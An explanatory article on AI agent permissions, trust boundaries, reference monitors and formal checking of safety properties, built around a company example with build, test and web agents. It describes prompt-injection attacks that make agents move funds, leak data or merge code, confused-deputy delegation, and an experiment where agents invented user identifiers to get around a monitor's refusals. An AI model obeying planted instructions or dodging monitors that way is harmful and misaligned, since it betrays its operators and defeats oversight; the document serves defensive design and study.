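# Trust boundaries and permissions of AI agents, and re-checking safety after they change

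## What are an AI agent's permissions and trust boundaries?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, remember and act. A language model by itself only turns text into text. The software around it, often called the harness, gives the model its instructions, stores notes between steps, finds requests for action in the model's output, and carries them out. A tool is one action that the harness offers to the model, such as searching a folder, running a program or making a payment. An agent's permissions are the actions that the systems around it allow, including which files it may read, which services it may call and what changes it may make. Its trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that should be trusted to different degrees, so something has to check what crosses.

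Much of the vocabulary for permissions and trust boundaries goes back to the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and its owners had to decide who could see what. AI agents raise the same questions, but an agent chooses its actions by reading text, some of which strangers wrote. It can also change while it holds its permissions, by gathering memories, gaining tools and starting other agents. When one agent starts another, the first is called the parent and the second the subagent.

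*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, treats the model and the harness together as what a user authorizes. Someone who checks only the model will miss a new memory or a rewritten planning loop, and either can change what the agent does with the same permissions.

### How agents reach tools and other agents

An interface is a defined channel through which data or requests pass between an agent and a tool, a person or another agent. Two open standards describe such channels. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. A program called a server offers functions, and the agent's software sends it requests containing a function's name and arguments. The software runs a separate client for each server, and in MCP's design those clients maintain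 the security boundaries between servers.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that describes its capabilities, and another agent can then give it a task and collect the result. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* emphasizes that agents can cooperate without access to each other's internal state. The drawback, noted on a page from the Agentic AI Foundation (which now hosts the standard), is that A2A does not describe which tools the other agent calls to finish the task.

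A system can use both MCP and A2A. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a financial planner in which a host agent takes the user's request and delegates market research to a data agent over A2A, while a transaction agent makes the investment through a bank's tool over MCP. MCP treats tools as trusted resources with well-defined interfaces, whereas A2A allows for peers that may be untrustworthy. Neither standard sets the trust boundaries of the combined system, so the planner's developer has to define them.

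### Principals, privileges and effective authority

A principal is any person, agent or program to which someone assigns permissions, and the permissions it holds at a given moment are its privilege set. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principal is the unit of accountability. In their airline example, a booking clerk may make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk may also print the full list of passengers for his flights. The airline can withhold the list from the booking clerk only because the computer identifies the two clerks as different principals.

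People often give an AI agent their own login. The agent's privilege set is then everything that the person may do, and the records cannot show which of them acted. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates it. Separate identities are also necessary for formal modeling, because a formal model cannot represent a limit on an agent that shares an identity with its user.

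A principal's effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through others, and even an accurate privilege set leaves out much of it. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a certain O'Hara could get at file X in any way. One has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Allegrini and colleagues describe how an agent's effective authority can exceed its privileges. An agent with no access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to a second agent, which has the credentials and uses the tool on the first agent's behalf. Each step may be within the rules. Security researchers have long called a program in the second agent's position a confused deputy, a privileged program that acts on instructions from someone with less privilege.

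The usual advice is least privilege. As Saltzer and Schroeder put it, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The rule probably matters more for agents than for ordinary software. A conventional program leaves an unneeded permission unused for years because none of its code calls for it, but an agent, as NIST points out, may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

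### The reference monitor

Permissions have no effect unless some component enforces them. The classic description of that component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force faced a threat that looks similar to the one from agents, because someone with a legitimate account could write and run arbitrary programs and might be hostile. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. For AI agents, the reference monitor is a component outside the agent's control that allows or refuses each protected action.

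Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run at every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder call checking every access "complete mediation", and they extend this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

A Honeywell system of the time shows how hard this is to satisfy. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check in full. Anderson's general rule is that any program exempt from the monitor becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. That apparatus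 is now called the trusted computing base, meaning the components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

For agents, a natural place for the monitor is a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call without parsing the rest of the message. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can distinguish a search from a payment but can't determine who is being paid. If the agent can also run commands on a machine with an internet connection, it can reach the network without MCP, and the gateway doesn't provide complete mediation even if it inspects every MCP message in full.

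### Why the model's output counts as untrusted

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read as data. A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only process. A sentence buried in a web page, an email or a code comment can therefore redirect the agent. In an example from Allegrini and colleagues, a malicious outside agent uses prompt injection to make the financial planner's transaction agent send funds to an unauthorized account. The attacker does not need to steal a password, because the transaction agent already has permission to move money. The effect can also outlast the conversation because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, an agent may turn what it reads into a memory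 or a reusable skill that steers later tasks.

A model's output therefore deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the model has read. Training a model to resist injection may make successful attacks rarer, but that isn't enough to support a claim that something never happens. Zhang and Zhang so allow for the possibility that the model, its instructions, memory, skills, generated code, tools and subagents are all adversarial. They trust the external monitor, which also stores the grants. They are choosing what the security argument may rely on, and a reader can accept that choice while thinking that the model behaves well nearly all the time.

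The same paper distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate when they ask what an agent "can" do. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what the harness lets the agent request, for instance by offering a tool for deploying software. Authority is the set of effects that the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. A coding agent might be able to work out how to publish a release and have a deployment tool, but the server could still refuse its request.

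Only authority is a safe basis for limiting an agent. Removing the deployment tool from an agent's list reduces its affordance, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands may still be able to deploy some other way. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain privileges. Competence is an even worse basis because it tends to rise with each new model. A check that assumes the agent will attempt everything its authority allows does not depend on how capable the model is, provided the model cannot break the monitor.

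### A build agent, a test subagent and a web agent

The example throughout is a company that keeps its source code in a repository. Programmers propose changes on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code, and a merge puts those changes into the main version. The company also has a signing key, a secret it uses to mark software as its own. Three agents work there.

| Agent | What it may do | Connections to the others |
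|---|---|---|
| Build agent | Read the repository, write a branch, run tests, read the signing key, merge code | May start the test subagent; receives text from the web agent |
| Test subagent | Read the repository, run tests | Child of the build agent |
| Web agent | Fetch web pages | Takes queries only from the user; returns text to the build agent |

The company wants three properties to hold:

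- **P1:** text from the web never leads to a merge without human approval.
- **P2:** the signing key never leaves the company network.
- **P3:** no child holds more than its parent.

The permissions in the table do not secure P1. The build agent reads web text and is allowed to merge code, so a page with planted instructions could cause a merge without any agent exceeding its privileges. A reference monitor has to hold the merge until a person approves it. That approval may not be a reliable check, because NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" by reflex.

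P2 concerns the movement of information. Once the build agent has read the key, the key can appear in anything the agent writes, so P2 depends on where that output can go. Suppose the repository and the test machines are inside the company network and cannot send data outside it. The web agent is then the only one of the three with a route to the outside, and it accepts no queries from the build agent. Reading a key and sending a query are harmless here unless information can pass from the first to the second.

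P3 holds in the table because both of the test subagent's permissions are among the build agent's. The web agent can fetch pages and the build agent cannot, but this does not breach P3 because the web agent is not another agent's child. P3 limits only the subagent's permissions. If the subagent reports its test results to the build agent, the build agent will read that text too, and a misleading report could still help cause a merge.

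### What a formal check is, and how it goes out of date

A formal check determines whether any possible run of a mathematical description of a system, called a formal model, violates a precisely stated property. It does this by exhaustive search or by proof. Testing gives weaker assurance. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", which try to break into a system on its owner's behalf, and observes that when such a team fails, the owner has learned only that the system's security is unknown. A formal check of P1 without the approval rule would fail and produce a counterexample: the user sends a query, the web agent fetches a page with hidden instructions, and the build agent receives the text and then performs a merge. With the rule, the check covers every order of events that the model allows.

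A security proof covers the model, not the running system. Before anyone certified a system, Anderson wanted both a proof that the modelled system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. Even after both are complete, the implementation can stop matching the model. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by storing the result of an authority check, because someone must update the stored result when authority changes. A finished proof is also a stored result, on a larger scale, and someone must update it when the system changes.

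Some of the changes that invalidate it are easy to overlook. Zhang and Zhang note that a tool's wrapper can stay the same while the remote service behind it changes, and that moving from testing code to deploying it alters the consequences of an agent's actions even when every component is unchanged. Suppose that someone at the company above stops typing queries by hand and lets the build agent send them directly to the web agent. The list of files and actions available to the build agent does not change, but a query can now contain the signing key, and the web agent will send it to an outside server. The earlier proof of P2 therefore no longer applies.

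## How is an agent's authority written down as a formal model?

A program can check an agent's authority only if someone has written that authority down in a form the program can search. The usual starting point is the access matrix. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, describes it as a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists what that principal may do to that object. The software company's three agents fit in a small one:

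| | Repository | Branch | Main version | Test machines | Signing key | Web | Build agent | Test subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build agent | read | write | merge | run | read | | | start |
| Test subagent | read | | | run | | | | |
| Web agent | | | | | | fetch | send text | |

Agents appear in both the rows and the columns because one agent can act on another. Checking P3, the rule that no child holds more than its parent, only requires comparing two rows. P1 and P2 are harder to check because the cell for merging can't record the condition "only after a person approves", and the entry for reading the signing key doesn't specify where the key may go next.

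Entries can change during a run, so the model also needs rules for changing them. In Lampson's system, a principal that owns an object may add entries to that object's column, and a principal that controls another may remove entries from the other's row. Some entries carry a "copy flag", which lets the holder pass them on. Lampson explains that without this flag, nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away. A checker has to follow these rules as well as read the table, because they determine which tables a run can reach. Even with only one possible action per cell, the 24 cells above allow 2^24 tables, about 16.8 million.

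### Access lists and capabilities

Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so real systems store only the filled ones. An access list stores a column of the matrix with its object. For example, the signing key's list has one entry, which lets the build agent read the key. A capability list stores a row with its principal. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, together with the actions its holder may take on that object. The idea dates from the 1960s. The test subagent holds two capabilities, one for reading the repository and one for running tests.

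Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions at any given moment, but they differ in how easily those permissions can be changed. The key's owner can revoke the build agent's access by deleting one line from an access list, whereas with capabilities the owner may have to find every copy that the build agent has passed on. Starting a subagent is easier with capabilities, because the parent hands over two of its own and nobody has to edit the repository's access list for a subagent that runs for ten minutes.

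An access-list model therefore has to include everyone who can edit a list, and a capability model has to include every channel through which a capability can travel. Those channels are harder to model for AI agents because many of today's credentials are just strings of characters, whereas Lampson could assume that the operating system kept capabilities where programs couldn't forge them. If one of these strings enters the build agent's context, the agent can copy it into anything it writes, so every text channel in the model can also carry authority.

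### Roles, attributes and relationships

A company with thousands of short-lived agents can't fill in cells by hand, so it writes rules that generate them. Role-based rules attach permissions to a role, such as "builder", and assign principals to roles. These rules are compact and easy to check, but a build agent correcting a typo gets the same authority as one preparing a release. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that roles cannot capture changing conditions such as the time or the device in use.

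Attribute-based rules compute each decision from facts about the request, which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) groups into the principal, the action, the resource and the conditions. The coalition, an industry group, recommends such rules for highly autonomous agents. They can express the approval in P1 by allowing the merge if a person has approved it. Their weak point is the source of each attribute. If the agent reports the purpose of its own request, that attribute deserves no more trust than the rest of the model's output. Attributes that change during a run also add states to the formal model, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations.

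Relationship-based rules derive permissions from a graph of who is connected to what. Formally, each object *o* and relation *r* has a set of users, and a request by *u* succeeds exactly when *u* is in that set. This suits agents that act for people. In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent may view a folder only if it has a chain of delegation from someone who may view the folder and an active session in the part of the organization the folder belongs to. If Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, the agent loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes the session, without anyone editing the folder's permissions.

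Relationship graphs are the most expressive of the three because they can represent roles as groups and many attribute rules as conditions on edges. However, Ibrahim and Li do not claim to have a general way to count, so a rule such as "three of five managers must approve" depends on a trusted component outside the graph. More importantly for P2, a permission to read does not restrict what the agent does with the contents afterwards.

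### Calls and their effects

The simplest permission list for an agent contains the names of its tools. It resembles the access matrix but is usually too weak, because a tool's name doesn't establish which specific actions are authorized. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about valid credentials.

One tool call can have several protected effects. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tests its reference monitor on a tool called "share_legal_packet", which reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checks only what the agent has already read will allow the call, because the agent has not yet read the ledger. The APPA monitor works out beforehand what data the call would bring in, and refuses the call if the recipient is not allowed to see that data. For this to work, someone has to write a contract for each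 tool that lists the data it returns, the effects it commits and the conditions it requires. The monitor relies on those contracts, so a wrong contract can make a dangerous call look safe.

A formal model has to represent a tool call's arguments as well as its effects, because an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger use the same tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can apply a different rule to each argument. For a messaging tool, it can require that the recipient come from trusted text while allowing the message body to contain material from the web. No model can list every possible argument, so whoever writes it has to group arguments into classes, such as recipients inside and outside the company. Classes that are too broad block harmless calls or let harmful ones through, but finer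 classes give the checker more cases to search.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

A correct list of effects can still miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three things that an agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the content can tell it to fetch the data and send it out. GitHub's MCP server combined them in one product, since it could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Separate tools can also create the combination, as in the Coalition for Secure AI's example of a support agent that gathers customer records through one tool and sends them out through another.

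Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people demonstrated such attacks, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The vendors fixed most of them by closing the outbound route. This route is probably the easiest of the three to remove, since an assistant without private data or outside content is often of little use.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change state or communicate externally (C). An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. Because the rule allows any one or two of these properties, checking permissions one at a time cannot enforce it, and the model needs a condition on the whole set.

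The build agent has all three of Meta's properties, because it receives web text, reads the signing key and merges code. It doesn't meet Willison's narrower version, because it has private data and untrusted content but no outbound channel. The web agent has untrusted content and an outbound channel but no private data. Together the two agents have all three, so the sets have to cover groups of connected agents.

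Satisfying the rule does not establish P1. If the company took away the signing key and did not count its own code as a sensitive system, the build agent would keep only A and C and would pass, but a web page could still cause a merge. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that satisfy it can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

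### Data flow as a labelled graph

To express P1 and P2 directly, the model has to follow data from one component to the next. Information-flow control does this by attaching a secrecy label and a trustworthiness label to data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases them as the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" According to *SPA* (2026), the secrecy label follows the Bell–LaPadula model and the trustworthiness label follows the Biba model.

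When an agent combines data, the labels combine as well. Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is its level of trust. Combining (*R*₁, *t*₁) with (*R*₂, *t*₂) gives (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)). Suppose the signing key is trusted and only the company's staff may read it, while a web page is untrusted and anyone may read it. Text based on both is untrusted, and only staff may read it. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input influenced a language model's answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined label of everything in the model's context.

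The company's agents then form a graph. The arrows show where data can go, and the brackets show who may read it and whether it is trusted:

```
  user                                      signing key
    | query                                      | key (staff only, trusted)
    v                                            v
web agent --- text (anyone, untrusted) ---> build agent --- merge ---> approval ---> main version
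    ^ pages in (anyone, untrusted)               ^ results in
    v queries out                                v task out
   web                                     test subagent
```

The drawing omits the stored code and the branch, which are inside the company network and connect only to the build agent and the test subagent. P1 now means that no path leads from the web to the main version once the approval step is deleted. P2 means that no path leads from the signing key to the web. A program can check both with an ordinary graph search, in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

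The graph also reveals an easily missed assumption about the user. The build agent presumably reports back to the user, who types queries for the web agent. Adding an arrow from the build agent to the user creates a path from the key through the build agent, the user and the web agent to the web. To keep P2, the company must either assume that the user won't paste the key into a query or put a filter in front of the web agent.

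Labels enforced during a run have a similar limit. FIDES blocks direct copying of secret data, but an observer may still learn something about the data from the agent's tool calls and their order. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee that would prevent this leak as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid calling tools that may write public data after any tool that may read secrets.

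### Authorization that depends on the task and the run

The graph treats the build agent as if it had always read both the key and a web page, though in many runs it will have read neither. A model that records what has happened so far can allow more actions while still preserving P1 and P2.

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its task, and the sensitive resources the run has already touched. When a task starts, the system takes an approved template for that kind of task and removes whatever the person or system behind the request isn't allowed to do. The remaining permissions are the task's ceiling. During the run, the agent's authority can shrink below the ceiling but never grow back, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet.

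Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. For ten minutes, it may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the vendor, and post a fixed-format summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has blocked access to the processor and the support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. A fixed permission list would have allowed the request because opening a support case was part of the original task.

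A common standard for binding a credential to its holder covers a request's method and address but not its body, so someone could change an argument, such as the recipient, after the check. Silverlock's model addresses this weakness by having the system freeze the complete request, check it, and then execute exactly that request.

Meta allows something similar to the ratchet. An agent may start with internet access but no access to private data, then permanently disable communication before it opens internal systems. At the software company, the build agent could merge freely until it receives web text, and would need approval after that. People would see fewer approval requests, which should reduce the consent fatigue that NIST warns about.

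The Agent Access Model proposes an architecture but reports no measurements, and Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will block harmless work. A running task cannot regain authority that has been removed, so the work has to continue in a newly authorized task. Agents that serve several people remain an unsolved problem. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that works for both has to keep their data apart or limit itself to what both may see.

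### The cost in precision and states

Labels make an agent much less useful if it has no way to recover from a refusal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive, and Kravchenko and colleagues measured the effect on 20 simulated office workflows. Their full system, running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 88% of its runs, but only 35% without the feature that suggests permitted ways around a refusal. No attack succeeded in either version, while 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded in comparison runs with open policies. The drop in completed runs is large, but twenty workflows are too few to predict results elsewhere.

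A perfect score on the AgentDojo benchmark no longer shows that a monitor works. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark in 2025, but the models tested in *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks without any policy enforcement.

One way to regain precision is to limit what untrusted text can convey. FIDES can keep a web page out of the main model's context and have a second model, which has no tools, answer a yes-or-no question about it. The page can then convey only one bit to the main model. APPA lets an agent start a temporary child agent that reads the page and returns only values from a fixed form. A hostile page can still cause a false answer, so whoever runs the system has to decide whether to trust the answer, and the formal model should state any such trust as an explicit assumption.

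Recording history makes the model larger. Suppose the company records whether each of its three agents has been exposed to web text and whether it has been exposed to the key. These six yes-or-no facts give 64 combinations. The model must also record the same two facts for the branch and for the main version, because a new run with an empty context may read a branch that an earlier run wrote after seeing a hostile page. If the record of that exposure disappeared with the earlier run, the new run could merge the branch without approval and violate P1. These four extra facts bring the total to 1,024 combinations, and each further agent or file multiplies the number by four.

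This growth is easier to manage when labels can only become stricter. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that with |*U*| possible readers and |*T*| levels of trust, a run's label can change at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times. Twenty readers and three trust levels allow about 3.1 million different labels, but a run changes label at most 22 times. The checker still has to cover every order in which those changes could occur.

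## Which safety properties can be checked, and how?

To cover every order of events, a checker treats the system as a set of states joined by transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the model records at one moment. For the software company, four yes-or-no facts do most of the work:

- *web*: text from the web has reached the build agent.
- *key*: the build agent has read the signing key.
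- *child*: the test subagent is running.
- *approved*: a person has approved the current version of the branch.

A transition is a step from one state to another, with a rule for when it may happen. Merging requires *approved* to be true and then makes it false, because the approval covered only that merge. Writing to the branch also makes *approved* false. Otherwise, after a person approved a harmless change, the build agent could replace it on instructions from a web page and merge the replacement. A run is a sequence of transitions from the starting state, where all four facts are false. A state is reachable if some run leads to it.

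An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. P3 (no child holds more than its parent) already has this form. P1 concerns an event, so the model needs a fifth fact, *bad merge*, which becomes true if the build agent ever merges while *web* is true and *approved* is false. P1 holds if *bad merge* is false in every reachable state. P2 needs a sixth fact, *leaked*, which becomes true if the key reaches the web agent. Extra facts like these record past events, so many rules about the order of events can be written as invariants.

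### Safety and liveness

P1, P2 and P3 are safety properties, meaning they rule out something bad in every run. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually in every run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a security team that must eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

A reference monitor can enforce many safety properties, because a violation happens at a definite step and the monitor can refuse that step. It cannot do the same for a liveness property, such as a requirement that an agent eventually close every ticket. An open ticket does not violate that requirement at any particular moment, since the agent might still close it later, and refusing actions will not make the agent close it.

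An agent that does nothing satisfies P1, P2 and P3, so safety properties alone do not describe a useful system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented user identifiers to get around a refusal, then got stuck when the monitor blocked those too. The experiment used two small open-weight models and nobody has replicated it, so the figures may not hold for stronger agents.

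### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of runs. A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all of its runs do. A computation tree logic (CTL) formula describes a branching tree of possible futures, with A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") before each temporal operator. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

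| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds in the next state |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later point |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later point |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds eventually, and φ holds at every point before that |
| AG φ | on every path, φ always holds |
| AF φ | on every path, φ holds eventually |
| AX φ | φ holds in every possible next state |
| EF φ | some path leads to a state where φ holds |

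An invariant has the form `AG φ`, so P2 becomes `AG(¬leaked)`, where ¬ means "not". The ticket rule is `AG(open → AF closed)`, which means that whenever a ticket is open, it is eventually closed in every possible future. LTL can express both rules, but it has no equivalent of EF, which is used to state that something could happen.

Small differences in a formula can change its meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues have a rule that an agent must confirm a computer's identity before isolating it from the network:

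`AG(host_from_qllm → A[¬call_isolate_host U call_confirm_host])`

The first condition means that a language model extracted the computer's name from untrusted text. Because U requires its second half to happen eventually, a plan that extracts the name and then stops also violates the formula, even though it isolates nothing. A formula meant to check only the order needs a weaker "until" that also holds if neither event occurs.

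Language models can translate English requirements into formal ones, but the translations can have the wrong meaning. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o wrote formal planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but with the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. A 2023 tool for translating requirements into LTL was right in 44.4% of cases on its own and 86.11% when it could ask a person about ambiguities. Newer models probably do better, but errors are still dangerous because a checker will pass an unsafe plan if the formula doesn't prohibit what makes it unsafe.

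### Thirty properties for a host agent and its tasks

Allegrini and colleagues wrote 30 formulas for systems that combine MCP and A2A. They start with a model of the host agent, which receives the user's request and distributes the work. It has eight components:

- the set of agents
- the wider set of external entities, which also includes tools
- the set of user tasks
- a registry of what each entity can do
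- a core, containing the language model, that works out what the user wants
- an orchestrator that divides the task into sub-tasks and collects the results
- a communication layer that makes the calls
- the set of states that the host agent can be in

The sub-tasks form a directed acyclic graph, where an arrow from one sub-task to another means that the second must wait for the first.

The second model describes the lifecycle of a single sub-task. The sub-task starts as "created", waits for any sub-tasks it depends on, becomes "ready", and goes through "dispatching" if an outside entity will do the work. It is then "in progress" until it is "completed" or "failed". A failed sub-task may be retried or given to a fallback entity, and it ends in "error" if those options run out. The user or an outside entity can also cancel it.

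| Kind of property | Host agent | Sub-task |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness: every request leads to a plan or a clarification | 1 | |
| Fairness: every outside call eventually gets a response | 2 | |
| Reachability: a desired state is possible | 2 | |
| Constraints on the next state | | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **14** |

Four of the formulas show the range:

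```
HP1    AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)
HP9    AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE))
HP15   EF(Resp_H)
TL9    AG((state = ERROR) → AX(state = ERROR))
```

HP1 means that every user request eventually gets a response. TL9 means that a sub-task in the error state stays there. The English version of HP15 is that the host agent can always reach a state in which it replies, but the formula only requires such a state to be reachable from the start. The formula `AG(EF(Resp_H))` would match the English version.

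HP9 is the closest of the 30 to an access rule. It allows the communication layer to call an external entity (EE) only if that entity has passed validation, written VM(EE). The authors assume the validation module works correctly. HP9 as stated does not specify when validation expires. If nothing makes VM(EE) false after it becomes true, a tool's owner can replace the service behind the tool and every later call will still satisfy the formula. To cover this case, a model needs a transition that makes VM(EE) false when the entity changes.

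Properties that look reasonable separately can also conflict. Suppose one sub-task ends in the error state and TL9 requires it to stay there. HP10 allows a sub-task to start only after everything it depends on has completed, so any sub-task that depends on the failed one never starts. HP11 allows a response only after the host agent has started every sub-task. Unless the host agent makes a new plan, the user never gets a response, which violates HP1. A model checker would find this run quickly.

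Circular delegation is one of two multi-agent failures that motivate the work of Allegrini and colleagues. Agent A passes a task to agent B, which passes it back to A, and the task never finishes. The acyclic graph doesn't prevent this because it records only the host agent's plan, which may not include the delegations between A and B. The loop does violate the fairness property HP13, which requires every A2A call to get a response. But Allegrini and colleagues also describe fairness as an assumption, and a checker that assumes HP13 will discard the runs that contain the loop.

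The second failure is the confused deputy from earlier, where an agent without access to a sensitive tool gets an agent with access to use it. HP9 stops calls to entities that have not passed validation, but here both the second agent and its tool have passed. None of the 30 formulas refers to the original requester's permissions. A property that catches this case has to track the original requester's identity along the chain and check each call against that requester's permissions.

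The paper specifies two models and 30 properties. It argues in a case study that particular properties would counter particular attacks, but it does not report running a checker on the models or on any implementation. It leaves deriving models from code, and checking those models, to future work.

### Model checking

Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 13 use temporal logic, four use theorem proving, and four use graphs or automata. Fifteen check a plan or policy before the agent acts, eight check while it acts, and six check afterwards. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search, they found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed.

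A model checker takes a finite model and a temporal formula. An explicit model checker handles states one at a time, and for an invariant it works as follows:

1. It puts the starting state on a list.
2. It takes a state from the list and tests the invariant there.
3. If the invariant holds, it works out every state that one transition can produce and adds the new ones to the list, recording where each came from.
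4. It repeats the second and third steps until it finds a violation or the list is empty.

An empty list means the check has passed and no run of the model, however long, violates the invariant. If the checker finds a violation, it traces its records back to the start and returns that run as a counterexample. For a liveness property, it searches for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the required event happening.

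A symbolic model checker handles whole sets of states at once by representing each set as a formula. In the company's model, the formula "*web* is true" represents half of all possible states, however many other facts the model contains. The checker computes a formula for the states reachable within one step, then within two, and so on until the set stops growing. This method can handle far more states than an explicit search, as long as the formulas stay compact.

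Nikolaou and colleagues use the model checker nuXmv to check an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. Their system, CaMeLoT, extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a short program, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. CaMeLoT turns each point in the program into a state and labels every value with its source, combining labels as in information-flow control.

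One sample plan reads messages from a channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address, and sends him a message. This breaks the rule `AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)`, because someone who posts in the channel could have supplied a false address. CaMeLoT converts the counterexample into plain English, and the planning model revises the plan until it passes or runs out of attempts. A loop could repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT lets the modelled program either continue or leave the loop after each round. This covers every real execution and some impossible ones, so the checker may reject a safe plan, but it won't miss a violation that occurs only after a certain number of rounds.

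The main limit is the size of the model being checked. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can take more than 100. The tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if developers fix the graph in advance. Checking fixed graphs still seems worthwhile, since 55% of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined failed a rule about human approval. Checking several agents together is much harder, because ten agents with 16 states each have up to 16^10 joint states, about 1.1 trillion.

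### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver searches for values of variables that make a formula true. Policy checks most often use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which can reason about numbers and text as well as yes-or-no facts. To check a policy, its author asks the solver to find a request that the policy allows but the requirement forbids.

Suppose the company allowed merges that either have approval or change only documentation. The question for P1 is whether any values satisfy this formula, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

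`(approved ∨ docs_only) ∧ web ∧ ¬approved`

The solver returns *docs_only* true, *web* true and *approved* false. A web page could therefore cause an unreviewed change to the documentation, so the exception breaks P1. If no values satisfied the formula, the policy would pass, meaning that no request the formula can describe violates the requirement. A solver may also stop without an answer, and the author shouldn't count that as a pass.

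This check covers one decision at a time. To check a whole run, the author has to give each step its own copy of the variables, and a pass then applies only to runs with at most that many steps.

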